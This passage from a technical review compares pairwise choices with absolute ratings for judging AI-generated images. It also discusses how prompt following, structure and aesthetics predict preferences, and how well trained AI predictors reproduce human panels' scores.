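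Each expert first gave every painting in their category a mark from 1 to 5 on each criterion. After a two-day break, they compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs and chose a winner or a tie on each criterion. This produced 3,750 marks and 45,900 choices. The researchers turned each expert's marks and choices into rankings and measured how well the rankings agreed with Kendall's $W$:

$$W = \frac{12\,S}{m^2(n^3 - n)}$$

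Each painting's total is the sum of its ranks from all $m$ experts. $S$ is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average, and $n$ is the number of paintings. $W$ is 1 if all the rankings are identical, and it would average 0.2 for five random rankings.

$W$ averaged 0.795 for choices and 0.697 for ratings, and choices did better in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and criterion. The correlation between two experts' rankings averaged 0.739 for choices and 0.621 for ratings. A separate calculation by criterion used a different reference and gave larger gaps throughout. In that calculation, the gain from using choices was largest for overall quality (0.275) and artistic conception (0.258), and smallest for coloration (0.181). Choices plausibly help most when a criterion is hard to describe, because the written levels then give raters the least guidance.

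The experts used the 1-to-5 scale very differently, although they had seen reference paintings for each level and could look at them again at any time. Individual experts' average marks ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. Some of that range may come from the paintings, since the three groups judged different ones. But the share of an expert's marks that were 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%, which is hard to explain by the paintings alone.

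Using only a few of the levels can explain the difference in $W$, because it leaves many paintings tied. Harshness doesn't affect $W$, since an expert who takes a point off every painting still ranks them in the same order. The amount of data also matters, because an expert's ranking from choices relied on about 24 comparisons per painting, which average out many of the errors, while the ranking from ratings relied on one mark per painting.

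To compare the two methods more fairly, Zhao and colleagues converted each expert's marks into choices for the same 612 pairs, counting equal marks as ties. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of the real choices (Krippendorff's alpha 0.373) and 28.7% of the converted ones (0.309), so averaging doesn't fully explain the advantage of choices. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) gives a general reason why sorting images by their marks can't simply replace asking for choices, which is that the two kinds of judgment have different random errors.

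The order of the tasks may have favoured pairwise choices. The experts always rated first, so they had already studied all 50 paintings by the time they compared them. The researchers chose this order to stop the comparisons from influencing the ratings, and they acknowledge that familiarity may have had some effect. They could have measured this effect by having half of the experts start with the comparisons.

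The other possible problem is the position of the paintings. Every expert chose painting A more than half the time (52.8% to 70.0%). This could come from how the researchers ordered the pairs or from a preference for one side of the screen. If all the experts saw each pair in the same arrangement, a shared preference for one side would increase their agreement without improving their judgments.

Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, also found that people agreed more and worked faster when they made choices than when they gave ratings. Eight people judged how well captions matched images, and any two of them agreed, on average, on 95% of the choices between image-caption pairs. This is weak evidence because each task had only ten questions and most of the choices were easy, between options previously rated about two points or more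 apart on a five-point scale.

### What an hour of work buys

The pairwise choices in PPAINT took about 108 expert-hours, compared with about 7 for the ratings, mainly because there were so many pairs. On average, an expert spent about 42 seconds comparing a pair and 34 seconds rating a painting on all five criteria.

Zhao and colleagues also tested how closely part of the panel could reproduce the full panel's ranking. One expert's choices took about 7.2 hours and had an average correlation of 0.860 with the ranking from all five experts' choices. Three experts' ratings took about 1.4 hours in total and had a correlation of 0.910 with the ranking from all five experts' ratings. Ratings therefore reproduced their full-panel ranking more closely in much less time, but this doesn't show that they are more accurate, because each method was compared only with its own full-panel ranking, which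 could be wrong.

Fewer comparisons might have worked nearly as well. When the researchers tried different numbers of pairs using an AI model's choices, the rankings stopped improving much well before 612 pairs. But linking 50 paintings into one ranking takes at least 49 comparisons, and an average expert could have made only about 40 in the 28 minutes they spent on ratings. A single expert therefore couldn't have produced a full ranking in that time.

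Ordinary image-quality tests give a different result. Pérez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk and colleagues (2019), in *From pairwise comparisons and rating to a unified quality scale*, measured both methods on distorted photographs from the TID2013 collection. People took 7.7 seconds to rate an image and 3.4 seconds to compare a pair. Ratings were also noisier, with an estimated random error 1.24 times that of judgments in a comparison.

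They then used these figures to simulate experiments with 30 images. Ten people making comparisons took 4,590 seconds in total and produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.978 with the true one. Thirty people giving ratings took 6,930 seconds in total and reached 0.973.

A rough formula shows why the two studies point in different directions. Suppose that $n$ items are close in quality and that raters compare every pair equally often. The number of choices that give the same precision as one mark is then about

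$$\frac{\pi\,(n-1)}{2\,c^2\,n}$$

A choice shows which item is better but leaves out by how much, which a mark would show. However, a choice involves two items at once, while a mark involves only one. If the errors are equal ($c = 1$), a choice is worth more than a mark when there are two items to compare (one mark is worth 0.79 choices) but less when there are 50 (one mark is worth 1.54 choices).

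In PPAINT, a comparison took about 1.26 times as long as a rating, so choices would be more efficient only if $c$ were above about 1.4. Zhao and colleagues don't report $c$. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found values of 0.8 for LIVE, another collection of distorted photographs, and 1.5 for compressed video, so PPAINT's value could be above or below 1.4. PPAINT is good evidence that choices produce more agreement when experts make a great many of them, but it doesn't show which method is better for a fixed budget.

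### Putting choices on the 1-to-5 scale

Zhao and colleagues combine the methods so that the choices determine the order of the paintings and a few of the ratings determine the level. They do this separately for each category and criterion, except for the last step:

1. They look for paintings whose marks the experts agreed on most closely and choose up to two each at levels 2, 3 and 4. These serve as anchors. They leave out levels 1 and 5 to avoid problems at the ends of the scale.
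2. Every painting starts with an Elo score of 1500, and the computer updates the scores by going through all the choices 150 times, in smaller and smaller steps.
3. After each pass, the computer moves every anchor 15% of the way towards a target score for its level. The targets for neighbouring levels are 400 Elo points apart.
4. An S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, converts the Elo scores into marks:

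$$\hat{m} = 1 + \frac{4}{1 + e^{-(aR + b)}}$$

The computer fits $a$ and $b$ to the anchors from all 15 combinations of category and criterion, so that they share one scale.

Suppose the anchors for levels 2, 3 and 4 are Elo scores of 1100, 1500 and 1900. The curve passes through all three if $a$ is 0.00275 and $b$ is −4.12. A painting with an Elo score of 1700 gets 3.5. One with 2300 gets 4.6, because the curve flattens towards the ends and can never go above 5. Two paintings that the experts would both have rated 5 can still have different scores.

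The researchers repeated the procedure with Davidson's model instead of Elo. With anchors, the two sets of scores differed by 0.157 points on average, compared with 0.282 points without them. The rankings were almost identical either way (both correlations were above 0.99), so the anchors mainly affect the level of the scores. This shows that the choice of formula hardly matters, but it is much weaker evidence that the scores are right, because both versions use the same pairwise choices, anchors and kind of curve. Each combination has only three to six anchors, so if the experts agreed on the wrong level for one of them, the scores of many other paintings would shift too.

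A company could use the same method for generated images, but raters would need to choose on each criterion separately, because an overall choice doesn't show whether a rater preferred an image for its hands or its lighting.

### Do both methods measure the same thing?

Mean opinion scores and pairwise choices agree closely when picture quality mostly means freedom from damage. Zerman, Hulusic and colleagues (2018), in *The Relation Between MOS and Pairwise Comparisons*, tested 60 compressed videos made from five originals. Fifteen people rated each video beside its original, and other groups compared pairs of videos. When people compared only versions of the same scene, the scores from their choices correlated with the mean opinion scores at 0.925. The relationship was nearly linear for each scene, but the slope varied between scenes.

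The researchers then added comparisons between different scenes, which raised the correlation to 0.979 and made the slopes much more alike. Extra comparisons within scenes didn't have this effect, so the improvement wasn't simply due to more data. Counting how often each video won gave a correlation of 0.80 with the opinion scores, compared with 0.93 from fitting a model.

In image benchmarks, raters normally compare images made from the same prompt. This works for ranking models, since every model generates an image for every prompt, but it doesn't put images from different prompts on one scale. The best orca image might have beaten only three bad ones, while the worst image of cats and pillows lost to three excellent ones. To score all the images on the same scale, raters would also have to compare some orcas with some cats, or rate a few images of each.

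Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also found that a straight line was good enough to convert between ratings and scaled choices, except for a few badly damaged images that did even worse in the choices than the line would predict. *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality* (2020) describes an earlier study that found a slight curve. Its own test shows a risk of fitting more complicated curves, because a cubic curve turned back on itself on the LIVE photographs, which would mean that an image could get better on one scale and worse on the other.

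The comparison is less clear when quality has several aspects. For *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 and pairwise choices for an AI model's written answers. On 500 pairs with both kinds of judgment, the ratings and choices disagreed 59.4% of the time. Zhao and colleagues describe this as disagreement within the same annotators. But Bansal and colleagues say they collected the two kinds of judgment independently, and they refer to the annotators "responsible for rankings" as if they were a separate group, so some of the disagreement may be between people.

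Most of the disagreements between ratings and choices involved ties. In 45% of the pairs, one method gave a tie and the other a winner, while in only 14.2% did the two methods give opposite winners. Bansal and colleagues also tested how often one person's choice matched the majority of three others, counting half a point if only one side called it a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scored in the same way, the ratings and choices agree about 63% of the time, so the two methods differ about as much as one person's choices differ from the majority's.

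Some reversals did result from the method. In one example, annotators choosing between two answers preferred a dense one to one they found dull, but the dense answer got the lower rating because it was too dense and didn't seem to follow the instructions. The same could happen with images. A dramatic picture may look clearly better than a plain one beside it, but a rater who sees it alone and works through the written rating levels may notice that a pillow is missing.

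The evaluation method can change which system looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one program on ratings and another on pairwise choices, then had each pick the best of 64 answers. When people judged the results by pairwise choice, the choice-trained program raised the win rate against a reference model by 11.2 percentage points, and the rating-trained program raised it by 5.3. When people gave ratings instead, the choice-trained program raised it by 4.3 points and the rating-trained program by 5.0. An image model trained on pairwise preferences will therefore probably do better in a pairwise test than in a rating test, so it is worth running both.

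### When to use which

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) found that in a variety of online tasks, pairwise choices were less noisy than ratings and usually faster, but contained less information. The noise in the choices determined which method gave the smaller error. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues later reanalysed several of these tasks. Choices were much more accurate for judging the pitch of piano notes (an error of 0.32, compared with 0.60 for ratings). For counting spelling mistakes, ratings had the smaller error (0.79, compared with 0.95), and the choices took longer in total, probably because people had to read two texts instead of one.

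People can see at a glance which of two images they prefer, but the levels of an aesthetic quality scale are hard to describe in words. Pairwise choices are therefore the better method for this criterion, especially if the models are similar or most of their images already get a 4 or 5.

Pairwise choices are less helpful for judging prompt following, because a rater has to check both images against a long prompt before choosing. Wiles and colleagues found that raters agree no more on these choices than on ratings from 1 to 5. A rating or a set of questions is also more useful to the developer, who needs to know that an object in the prompt, such as a pillow, is missing from the image even if every other model left it out too.

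For structural accuracy, the choice of method depends on what the company wants to decide. To choose which of two model versions to release, it can collect a few thousand pairwise choices between their images, which will show which version draws better hands. But if it wants to know whether the hands are good enough to release, it needs absolute ratings on a scale with a written description of each level, because the better version may still get one hand in three wrong.

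The number of items also matters. Six models make only 15 pairs, so a company can easily compare them all. The 24 images that they produce for one prompt make 276 pairs, so if a panel wants a score for every image, rating them is much less work. A panel that uses pairwise choices can save time by avoiding pairs with an obvious winner. TID2013 used a tournament in which the first pairs were random and later ones matched images with similar numbers of wins.

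When it isn't obvious which method is better, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues recommend a pilot study in which people use both on a small set of images. They advise ratings if $c$ is below 1 and pairwise choices if it is above 1. This rule leaves out how long each judgment takes, so the company should record the time too. A rating that is 20% noisier than a pairwise choice but takes half as long may still give more precise scores for the same total time.

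## How the separate scores predict which image people prefer

Anyone with both ratings and pairwise choices for the same images can work out how much a higher score on each criterion raises the chance that people choose an image. Dong and colleagues did this with ByteDance's data in *MEF*. They conclude that prompt following matters most to every group of raters and that structural accuracy makes almost no difference to ordinary users, though both conclusions need some qualification.

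### The two rankings

For each comparison, ByteDance's software picks a prompt at random and shows one image from each of two anonymous models. It favours pairs of models that have been compared less often or are evenly matched, because comparing them narrows the confidence intervals fastest. A model usually needs more than 4,000 comparisons to enter the ranking, and its confidence interval can be no more than 20 Elo points wide.

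An image wins if it is better on at least one of the three criteria and no worse on the others. If two images show the right cats and pillows in equally attractive light, but a cat in one image has five legs, the other image wins. If only the image with the five-legged cat has both pillows, the rater has to decide which fault is more serious.

The next table shows the scores from the 62,736 expert and 106,287 public comparisons. The last column gives August 2025 scores from an outside ranking by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Scores are comparable only within a column.

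| Model | Experts | Public | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,205 | 1,067 | 1,164 |
| Seedream 3.0 | 1,178 | 1,084 | 1,166 |
| Imagen 3 | 1,100 | 1,031 | 1,097 |
| Ideogram 3.0 | 1,078 | 1,007 | 1,093 |
| Luma | 1,076 | 1,017 | 1,040 |
| Flux.1 Kontext [pro] | 1,062 | 1,019 | 1,101 |
| Reve Image 1.0 | 1,061 | 986 | 1,090 |
| Ideogram 2.0 | 1,054 | 984 | 1,045 |
| Seedream 2.1 | 1,032 | 1,017 | Not listed |
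| Recraft V3 Raw | 1,021 | 997 | 1,114 |
| Flux 1.1 [pro] | 1,011 | 992 | 1,083 |
| Midjourney V6.1 | 1,000 | 989 | 1,047 |

ByteDance's own model does well here, but outside voters also put it level with GPT-4o at the top. The voters disagree most clearly with ByteDance's expert raters about Recraft, which they rank third and the experts rank tenth.

Across the six models with published marks, the experts' Elo scores correlate at 0.99 with the average marks for prompt following, 0.96 with those for structural accuracy and 0.02 with those for aesthetic quality. For the public's Elo scores, the correlations are 0.90, 0.84 and 0.25. GPT-4o ranks first with the experts despite scoring only 3.17 for aesthetic quality. Midjourney ranks last, although its 3.38 for aesthetic quality is only 0.01 below the best score. (According to the paper's text, Flux 1.1 is the lowest of the six, but Midjourney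 is 11 points lower in the table.)

These correlations can't show whether prompt following or structure matters more, because the six models rank in the same order on both. Individual comparisons are more informative.

### What a better mark is worth

Dong and colleagues used logistic regression, which predicts the winner of each comparison from the differences between the two images' marks. In its simplest form, the probability that image A beats image B is

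$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_p\,\Delta p + \beta_s\,\Delta s + \beta_a\,\Delta a)}}$$

where $\Delta p$ is A's mark for prompt following minus B's, and $\Delta s$ and $\Delta a$ are the same differences for structure and aesthetics. The computer finds the weights $\beta_p$, $\beta_s$ and $\beta_a$ that make the actual results most likely. The curve is the one from the Bradley–Terry model, with the images' marks in place of the models' strengths.

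Dong and colleagues first standardised the marks, so that a difference of 1 means one standard deviation on every criterion. They also added terms that let the effect of one criterion depend on the others and on the starting level. For each criterion, the published table summarises the results as how many percentage points the win rate rises above 50% when an image is one standard deviation better on that criterion and equal on the other two.

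| Raters | Prompt following | Structural accuracy | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| General users | 12.5 | 0.7 | 7.1 |
| Experts | 37.7 | 14.2 | 10.9 |
| Designers | 26.0 | 10.0 | 22.1 |

When one image scores a standard deviation higher than another on prompt following, general users choose it 62.5% of the time and experts 87.7%. Both groups include designers.

It would be wrong to add these points together. An image that was one standard deviation better on all three criteria would then win 112.8% of the experts' comparisons. The effects do add up, apart from the extra terms, when the win rate $p$ is converted to log-odds:

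$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \ln\frac{0.625}{0.375} \approx 0.51, \qquad \ln\frac{0.877}{0.123} \approx 1.96$$

The experts' three effects add up to about 3 in log-odds, which corresponds to a win rate of 95%. The next table converts all nine effects to win rates and gives each one's share of its row.

| Raters | Prompt following | Structural accuracy | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| General users | 0.51 (62%) | 0.03 (3%) | 0.29 (35%) |
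| Experts | 1.96 (66%) | 0.58 (20%) | 0.44 (15%) |
| Designers | 1.15 (46%) | 0.41 (16%) | 0.95 (38%) |

All three criteria have larger effects on experts' choices than on general users' choices, which fits the wider spread of the experts' Elo scores. However, aesthetic quality makes up a much smaller share of the combined effect for experts than for general users.

Ties could explain some of the difference in size. If half of the public's comparisons ended in a tie and the better image won 75% of the rest, counting each tie as half a win would give

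$$0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.75 = 0.625$$

which is exactly the general users' win rate for prompt following. ByteDance counts ties this way in its rankings, but the paper doesn't specify how the regression treats them. Ties would shrink all three effects by similar proportions, though, so they can't explain why structure's share is 20% for experts and 3% for the public.

### Why Midjourney does better in art

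The experts' weights also vary with the use that a prompt represents. The table gives percentage points above 50%, as before.

| Use | Prompt following | Structural accuracy | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 32.7 | 12.5 | 10.4 |
| Entertainment | 35.8 | 15.1 | 10.9 |
| Functional design | 38.5 | 18.6 | 9.4 |
| Aesthetic design | 38.6 | 13.9 | 10.0 |
| Film | 40.6 | 11.3 | 8.7 |

Prompt following counts least in art, where a loose interpretation may be welcome, and most in film, where an image has to fit a story. Structure counts most in functional design, which includes teaching slides and product manuals. The weight on aesthetic quality hardly changes across fields and is slightly lower for art than for entertainment, so the experts don't seem to value beauty more in art.

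Dong and colleagues use these weights to explain why Midjourney ranks better in art. Its expert Elo score is 1,003 in art but only 910 in film. Ideogram 2.0 seems to be the baseline for the scores for separate uses, since it has exactly 1,000 for every use. Midjourney was therefore almost level with Ideogram 2.0 in art, but would be expected to win only 37% of comparisons against it in film.

The simpler explanation, that Midjourney follows art prompts better, is enough to account for its results relative to Flux 1.1. The next table shows Midjourney's lead over Flux in expert marks and Elo scores.

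| Use | Prompt following | Structural accuracy | Aesthetic quality | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | +0.21 | +0.08 | +0.26 | +43 |
| Film | −0.28 | −0.05 | +0.25 | −35 |

Midjourney's aesthetic lead is almost the same in both categories, so the big change is in prompt following. Since Midjourney leads on all three criteria in art, any positive weights would put it ahead there. The different weights may widen the gap, but they aren't needed to explain the reversal.

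### Experts who mark and vote

The same expert panel gave both the marks and the votes, so the experts' strong weights may partly reflect the panel's own taste. If most of the panel likes a glossy style, its members will give glossy images high aesthetic marks and also vote for them. Aesthetic marks will then predict votes in the regression, even if nobody outside the panel shares that taste.

The voting rule causes a more basic problem because it uses the same three criteria. An expert who follows it has to choose the image with better structure when the other two criteria are equal, so structure is bound to get a positive weight. ByteDance's scoring rules also describe the comparison as mainly a measure of how well an image satisfies the prompt, so the experts' heavy weight on prompt following may partly reflect their instructions. ByteDance could reduce the first problem by using half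 of the panel's marks to predict the other half's votes. For the second, it would have to ask some people which image they prefer without mentioning any criteria.

The public's votes are a better test in this respect, because they come from people other than the experts who scored the images. But the regression still uses the experts' scores, so it shows how well expert opinion predicts public choices. General users might care a great deal about beauty but judge it differently from the panel. The 7.1-point weight on aesthetics would then understate how much beauty matters to them.

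The regression also uses fewer comparisons than the rankings. A comparison is usable only if both images have marks, and the paper publishes marks for only six models, but the rankings include at least 17. If all pairs of 17 models had been compared equally often, 15 of the 136 pairs would be usable, or about 7,000 expert and 12,000 public comparisons. That should be enough to establish the large weights, but the paper gives no confidence intervals, and the public's weight of 0.7 points for structure may not differ from zero.

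### How long is a standard deviation?

Standardising the marks makes the three weights comparable in one sense, but hides how many points on the 1-to-5 scale each one represents. If marks for prompt following range widely while most images get a 3 for aesthetic quality, a standard deviation might be 1.2 points for the first and 0.5 for the second. For general users, one more point for prompt following would then add 0.43 to the log-odds ($0.51/1.2$), and one more point for aesthetic quality would add 0.57 ($0.29/0.5$, before rounding).

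The paper doesn't give the standard deviations of the scores. For general users, a point of aesthetic quality counts for more than a point of prompt following if the prompt-following scores are more than 1.8 times as spread out as the aesthetic scores. For experts, they would have to be more than 4.4 times as spread out, so the experts' order of priorities is much less likely to be reversed.

GPT-4o and Seedream 3.0 provide a rough test. GPT-4o leads by 0.29 on prompt following and 0.36 on structure, and Seedream leads by 0.22 on aesthetics. The public prefers Seedream by 17 Elo points, which is probably more than chance given the width of the confidence intervals. If the spread is the same for structure as for prompt following, the general users' weights predict this result only if marks for prompt following are at least 2.5 times as spread out as those for aesthetics. In that case, a point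 of aesthetic quality is worth about 1.4 times as much to the public as a point of prompt following, and a developer might do well to work on looks. If the spreads are more alike, the simple weights get the public's two favourite models in the wrong order, and something that the marks don't capture must be attracting votes to Seedream. (This calculation leaves out the regression's extra terms.)

### Does the public ignore bad hands?

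Structure may still matter to developers, even though its weight is only 0.7 points. The models' average structure scores are all above 3, and Dong and colleagues suggest that small errors in hands or background objects rarely affect the public's choices, while faults bad enough to earn a 1 or 2 still do. An average effect can hide such a pattern. Suppose a drop from 5 to 3 had no effect, but a further drop to 2 lowered the log-odds of being preferred by 1.5. An image that scored 2 because it showed a five-legged cat would then lose 82% of its comparisons with an otherwise equal image. But if few images had such faults, the average effect of structure would be tiny.

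Part of the effect may also appear under aesthetics, because a ruined face lowers a portrait's aesthetic mark too. The experts' marks for structure have a correlation of about 0.27 with their marks for aesthetics and 0.14 with those for prompt following. An image one standard deviation better on structure will therefore tend to be slightly better on the other criteria as well. In log-odds, its expected advantage with general users is about

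$$0.03 + 0.27 \times 0.29 + 0.14 \times 0.51 \approx 0.18$$

which gives a win rate of about 54% instead of 50.7%. That is still a small effect.

A scarcity of bad faults doesn't explain the difference between the groups, because experts and general users compared images from the same collection.

An older and much larger dataset also suggests that people's overall choices contain little information about structure. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) had 170 annotators judge 918,315 pairs of images. Three people rated both images in each pair from 1 to 5 for aesthetics, alignment, detail quality and overall quality. Detail quality covers textures as well as distorted faces, hands and limbs. PickScore, a program that other researchers trained on people's overall choices, predicted the winner about 71% of the time for aesthetics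 and for alignment, but only 56.7% of the time for detail, where guessing would give 50%.

Such programs can learn to detect these faults, since one that Zhang and colleagues trained only on the detail judgments reached 76.8%. The images came from older models such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, which made many serious mistakes, so a lack of serious faults probably isn't the explanation. People often seem to tolerate a bad hand when they choose an image overall.

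These weights don't show what would happen if a developer improved one criterion, because other qualities can affect both the marks and the votes. The attractiveness of a face may be one such quality. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* describes an experiment in which participants ranked sets of four faces. They believed all four were AI-generated, but two were real photographs. They later rated how attractive each face was. The researchers compared only the two photographs in each set, so they could study the effect of attractiveness without differences in how well a model had drawn the faces.

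If the models with the best aesthetic scores also generate the most attractive faces, the weight on aesthetics will include some of the faces' appeal. Better lighting might then win fewer votes than you would expect from the weight. To measure the value of one improvement, a company would have to change only that, such as by adding a missing pillow to some of the images, and see how much the win rate rises.

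### One score with fixed weights

Once a company has weights, it is tempting to combine the criteria into a single score and stop collecting votes. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *VisionReward*, did this with much finer criteria. An AI model answers 61 yes-or-no questions about an image, and the score is the sum of the weights for the questions it answers with yes:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{61} w_i x_i$$

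Here $x_i$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The weights come from a logistic regression on 44,000 pairs of images that people compared. The score predicted 81.7% of the choices in a test set from HPDv2, the collection that also supplied more than half of those 44,000 pairs. On a new set of 500 pairs, it predicted 59.5%. All the competing programs did worse on the new set too, so the drop doesn't prove that the weights transfer badly. The new set's images all came from one model, which probably made the pairs harder to tell apart.

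Weights affect which image wins only when each image is better on at least one dimension. Xu and colleagues selected 5,270 pairs of AI-generated videos for training because the weighted scores within each pair were far apart. In 1,456 of these pairs (28%), the video with the higher total was worse on at least one dimension. They got better results when they trained only on pairs without such a trade-off.

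The best-known weighted score in ByteDance's paper is the one for Alibaba's Wan. Dong and colleagues say its weights come from a regression over 14 sub-criteria. According to the developers' report, *Wan* (2025), the sub-criteria are automatic measures, such as smoothness and the accuracy of spatial positions, and the weights are the correlations between these measures and human scores. The human scores come from more than 5,000 comparisons of videos, including some generated by Wan.

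Weighting measures by their correlation with human scores can give very different weights from a regression. Suppose two measures have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, but only the first affects what people prefer. If the first has a correlation of 0.6 with the human scores, the second will have a correlation of $0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$ with them. Weighting by correlation would give the second measure 44% of the total weight, while a regression would give it a weight of zero. A composite weighted by correlation can therefore count the same quality several times if several measures capture it.

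The weights also determined which model came first. With the weights, Wan 14B scores 0.724 and OpenAI's Sora 0.700. A plain average of the same 14 measures gives Sora 0.717 and Wan 0.715. Weighting by human preference is more defensible than weighting every measure equally, but here it turned a 0.002 lead for Sora into a 0.024 lead for Wan, whose developer chose the method. The report also includes human comparisons of finished videos, but it names only Runway among the four competitors, so they don't show whether people prefer Wan or Sora.

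The same thing can happen with ByteDance's six models. The next table shows the weight aesthetic quality would need for one model to overtake another, if prompt following and structural accuracy split the rest equally.

| Change in the order | Weight needed on aesthetic quality |
|---|---|
| Midjourney V6.1 overtakes Flux 1.1 [pro] | 32% |
| Seedream 3.0 overtakes GPT-4o | 60% |
| Midjourney V6.1 overtakes Ideogram 3.0 | 61% |
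| Midjourney V6.1 overtakes Imagen 3 | 68% |
| Midjourney V6.1 overtakes GPT-4o | 83% |
| Midjourney V6.1 overtakes Seedream 3.0 | Impossible |

If a standard deviation were the same size on all three criteria, Flux would rank ahead of Midjourney with the experts' 15% weight on aesthetics, but behind it with the designers' 38%. The general users' weights for the three criteria give the two models almost the same score. The models are also only 3 Elo points apart in the public's votes, but this is weak confirmation because the weights come from the same votes.

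Dong and colleagues object to fixed weights because priorities differ between groups of users and change over time. Their results support the first claim well. They did not test the second, which would require repeating the regression in later years, but it is plausible. If nearly every model followed prompts perfectly, differences in prompt following would decide few comparisons, however much people cared about it.

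Some newer benchmarks avoid fixed weights. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) keeps separate rankings for alignment, perceptual quality and aesthetics. For *KnowVis*, a 2026 benchmark of factual knowledge, Yu and colleagues had people rate their overall satisfaction directly instead of calculating it from the other scores. On 100 open-ended prompts, Google's Nano Banana 2 led on factual correctness, instruction following and overall satisfaction, while Midjourney V7 was strong on aesthetics but weaker on factual correctness. All the prompts required knowledge, so factual errors probably mattered more than they would with ordinary prompts. A developer who collects overall ratings alongside the separate ones can estimate new weights for each kind of prompt and each group of users.

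## AI models as substitutes for the panel

ByteDance's experts have to give 9,048 marks for every model they test, and again for each new version. An AI model can do the same work far more cheaply. A developer can train one to predict people's scores, using images that people have already marked, or give a general vision-language model (one that takes both pictures and text as input) written rules for marking images. *MEF* (Dong et al., 2025) argues that automatic methods can handle prompt following but struggle with structural accuracy and aesthetic quality. Newer results support this claim for general models, but much less clearly for models trained on people's scores.

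### Learning from a panel's marks

Zhang, Kou and colleagues, in *Q-Eval-100K*, collected 960,000 marks for 60,000 images and 40,000 videos. More than 200 people gave separate marks from 1 to 5 for visual quality and alignment with the prompt. Each of the 80,000 training items got at least three marks per criterion, and each of the 20,000 test items at least 12:

$$80{,}000 \times 2 \times 3 + 20{,}000 \times 2 \times 12 = 960{,}000$$

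Half of the marks therefore went to a fifth of the items. This makes sense because random errors in the training scores partly cancel out over many items, while errors in the test scores make a good predictor look worse than it is. The researchers also hid 5,000 items that experts had already scored, and rejected any batch whose marks had a correlation of 0.8 or less with the experts' scores.

They then trained Qwen2-VL, an open model from Alibaba, to rate an item with one of the five standard words from "bad" to "excellent". The model calculates a probability $p_j$ for each word, and the score is a weighted average:

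$$\hat{r} = \sum_{j=1}^{5} p_j w_j$$

The weights $w_j$ run from 0 for "bad" to 1 for "excellent" in steps of 0.25. If the model gives an image a 10% chance of "excellent", 60% of "good", 20% of "fair" and 10% of "poor", the score is 0.675, or 3.7 on a scale of 1 to 5. Two images that would both get "good" can therefore have different scores.

*LMM4LMM* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) introduces EvalMi-50K, a dataset of 50,400 images that 24 models made from 2,100 prompts. Sixteen people rated every image for perception (detail, colour, distortion and authenticity) and for correspondence with the prompt, and answered a yes-or-no question about it. Before averaging the ratings, the researchers converted each one into the number of standard deviations above or below that person's average. This removes differences in how harshly people rate and how much of the scale they use.

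*EvalMuse-40K* (Han, Fan and colleagues, 2024), a project of Nankai University and ByteDance, collected ratings for 40,000 images from 20 models. Half of the 4,000 prompts came from real users. Annotators rated each image from 1 to 5 for alignment with its prompt, judged each element of the prompt separately, and labelled structural faults in people, animals and objects. If the first three ratings for an image differed by two points or more, the researchers collected additional ones. Their predictor, FGA-BLIP2, covers only alignment.

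### What the correlations measure

Researchers usually report how well a predictor's scores correlate with the panel's mean opinion scores. The Pearson correlation (PLCC) measures how close the relationship is to a straight line. The Spearman correlation (SRCC) compares only the rankings. If $d_i$ is the difference between an image's two ranks and there are $n$ images without ties, then

$$\mathrm{SRCC} = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

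The Kendall correlation (KRCC) looks at every pair of images. With $C$ pairs in the same order on both lists and $D$ pairs in opposite orders,

$$\mathrm{KRCC} = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

All three coefficients are 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random guessing. Kendall's is the easiest to interpret. The LMM4LMM predictor's 0.73 for correspondence means that it puts about 87% of pairs of images in the same order as the panel.

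None of the three would show that a predictor scores every image one point too high, so a developer who needs an absolute standard also has to compare the predicted scores directly with the panel's.

### How accuracy differs by criterion

The next table gives Spearman correlations for single images. Each pair of rows compares the same general model before and after the researchers trained it on human ratings.

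| Test images | Model | Prompt following | Quality or perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-Eval-100K | Qwen2-VL, before training | 0.529 | 0.071 |
| Q-Eval-100K | Qwen2-VL, after training | 0.822 | 0.732 |
| EvalMi-50K | InternVL2.5, before training | 0.551 | 0.260 |
| EvalMi-50K | InternVL2.5, after training | 0.897 | 0.886 |

Before training, both models could predict to some extent whether an image matched its prompt, but could barely predict how good it looked to people. After training, the gap between the criteria was much smaller in the first dataset and had almost disappeared in the second. A general model has presumably learned from captions what pictures show, but few captions mention that a hand is badly drawn.

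The instructions also mattered much more for quality than for alignment. Zhang and colleagues told their model to look for distortions and attractive features, weigh them and then decide. When they left out these steps, the correlation fell from 0.732 to 0.504 for quality but only from 0.822 to 0.805 for alignment.

"Quality" and "perception" both combine structure with looks, so these datasets can't be used to test the two parts of Dong and colleagues' claim separately. RichHF-18K allows separate tests because its annotators rated plausibility and aesthetics individually. In *ImageDoctor*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a predictor on this dataset that marks suspicious regions, then describes the problems, then gives scores. The next table compares its Spearman correlations with those of the original predictor from *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*.

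| Predictor | Prompt following | Plausibility | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original RichHF predictor | 0.496 | 0.681 | 0.589 |
| ImageDoctor | 0.799 | 0.711 | 0.662 |

ImageDoctor fits the claim that prompt following is the easiest criterion for a machine, but the original predictor was worst at it. ImageDoctor's gain over that predictor was larger on prompt following than on structure and aesthetics combined, probably because it uses a newer vision-language model that is much better at interpreting text. Prompt following therefore became easy for machines only when the underlying models improved.

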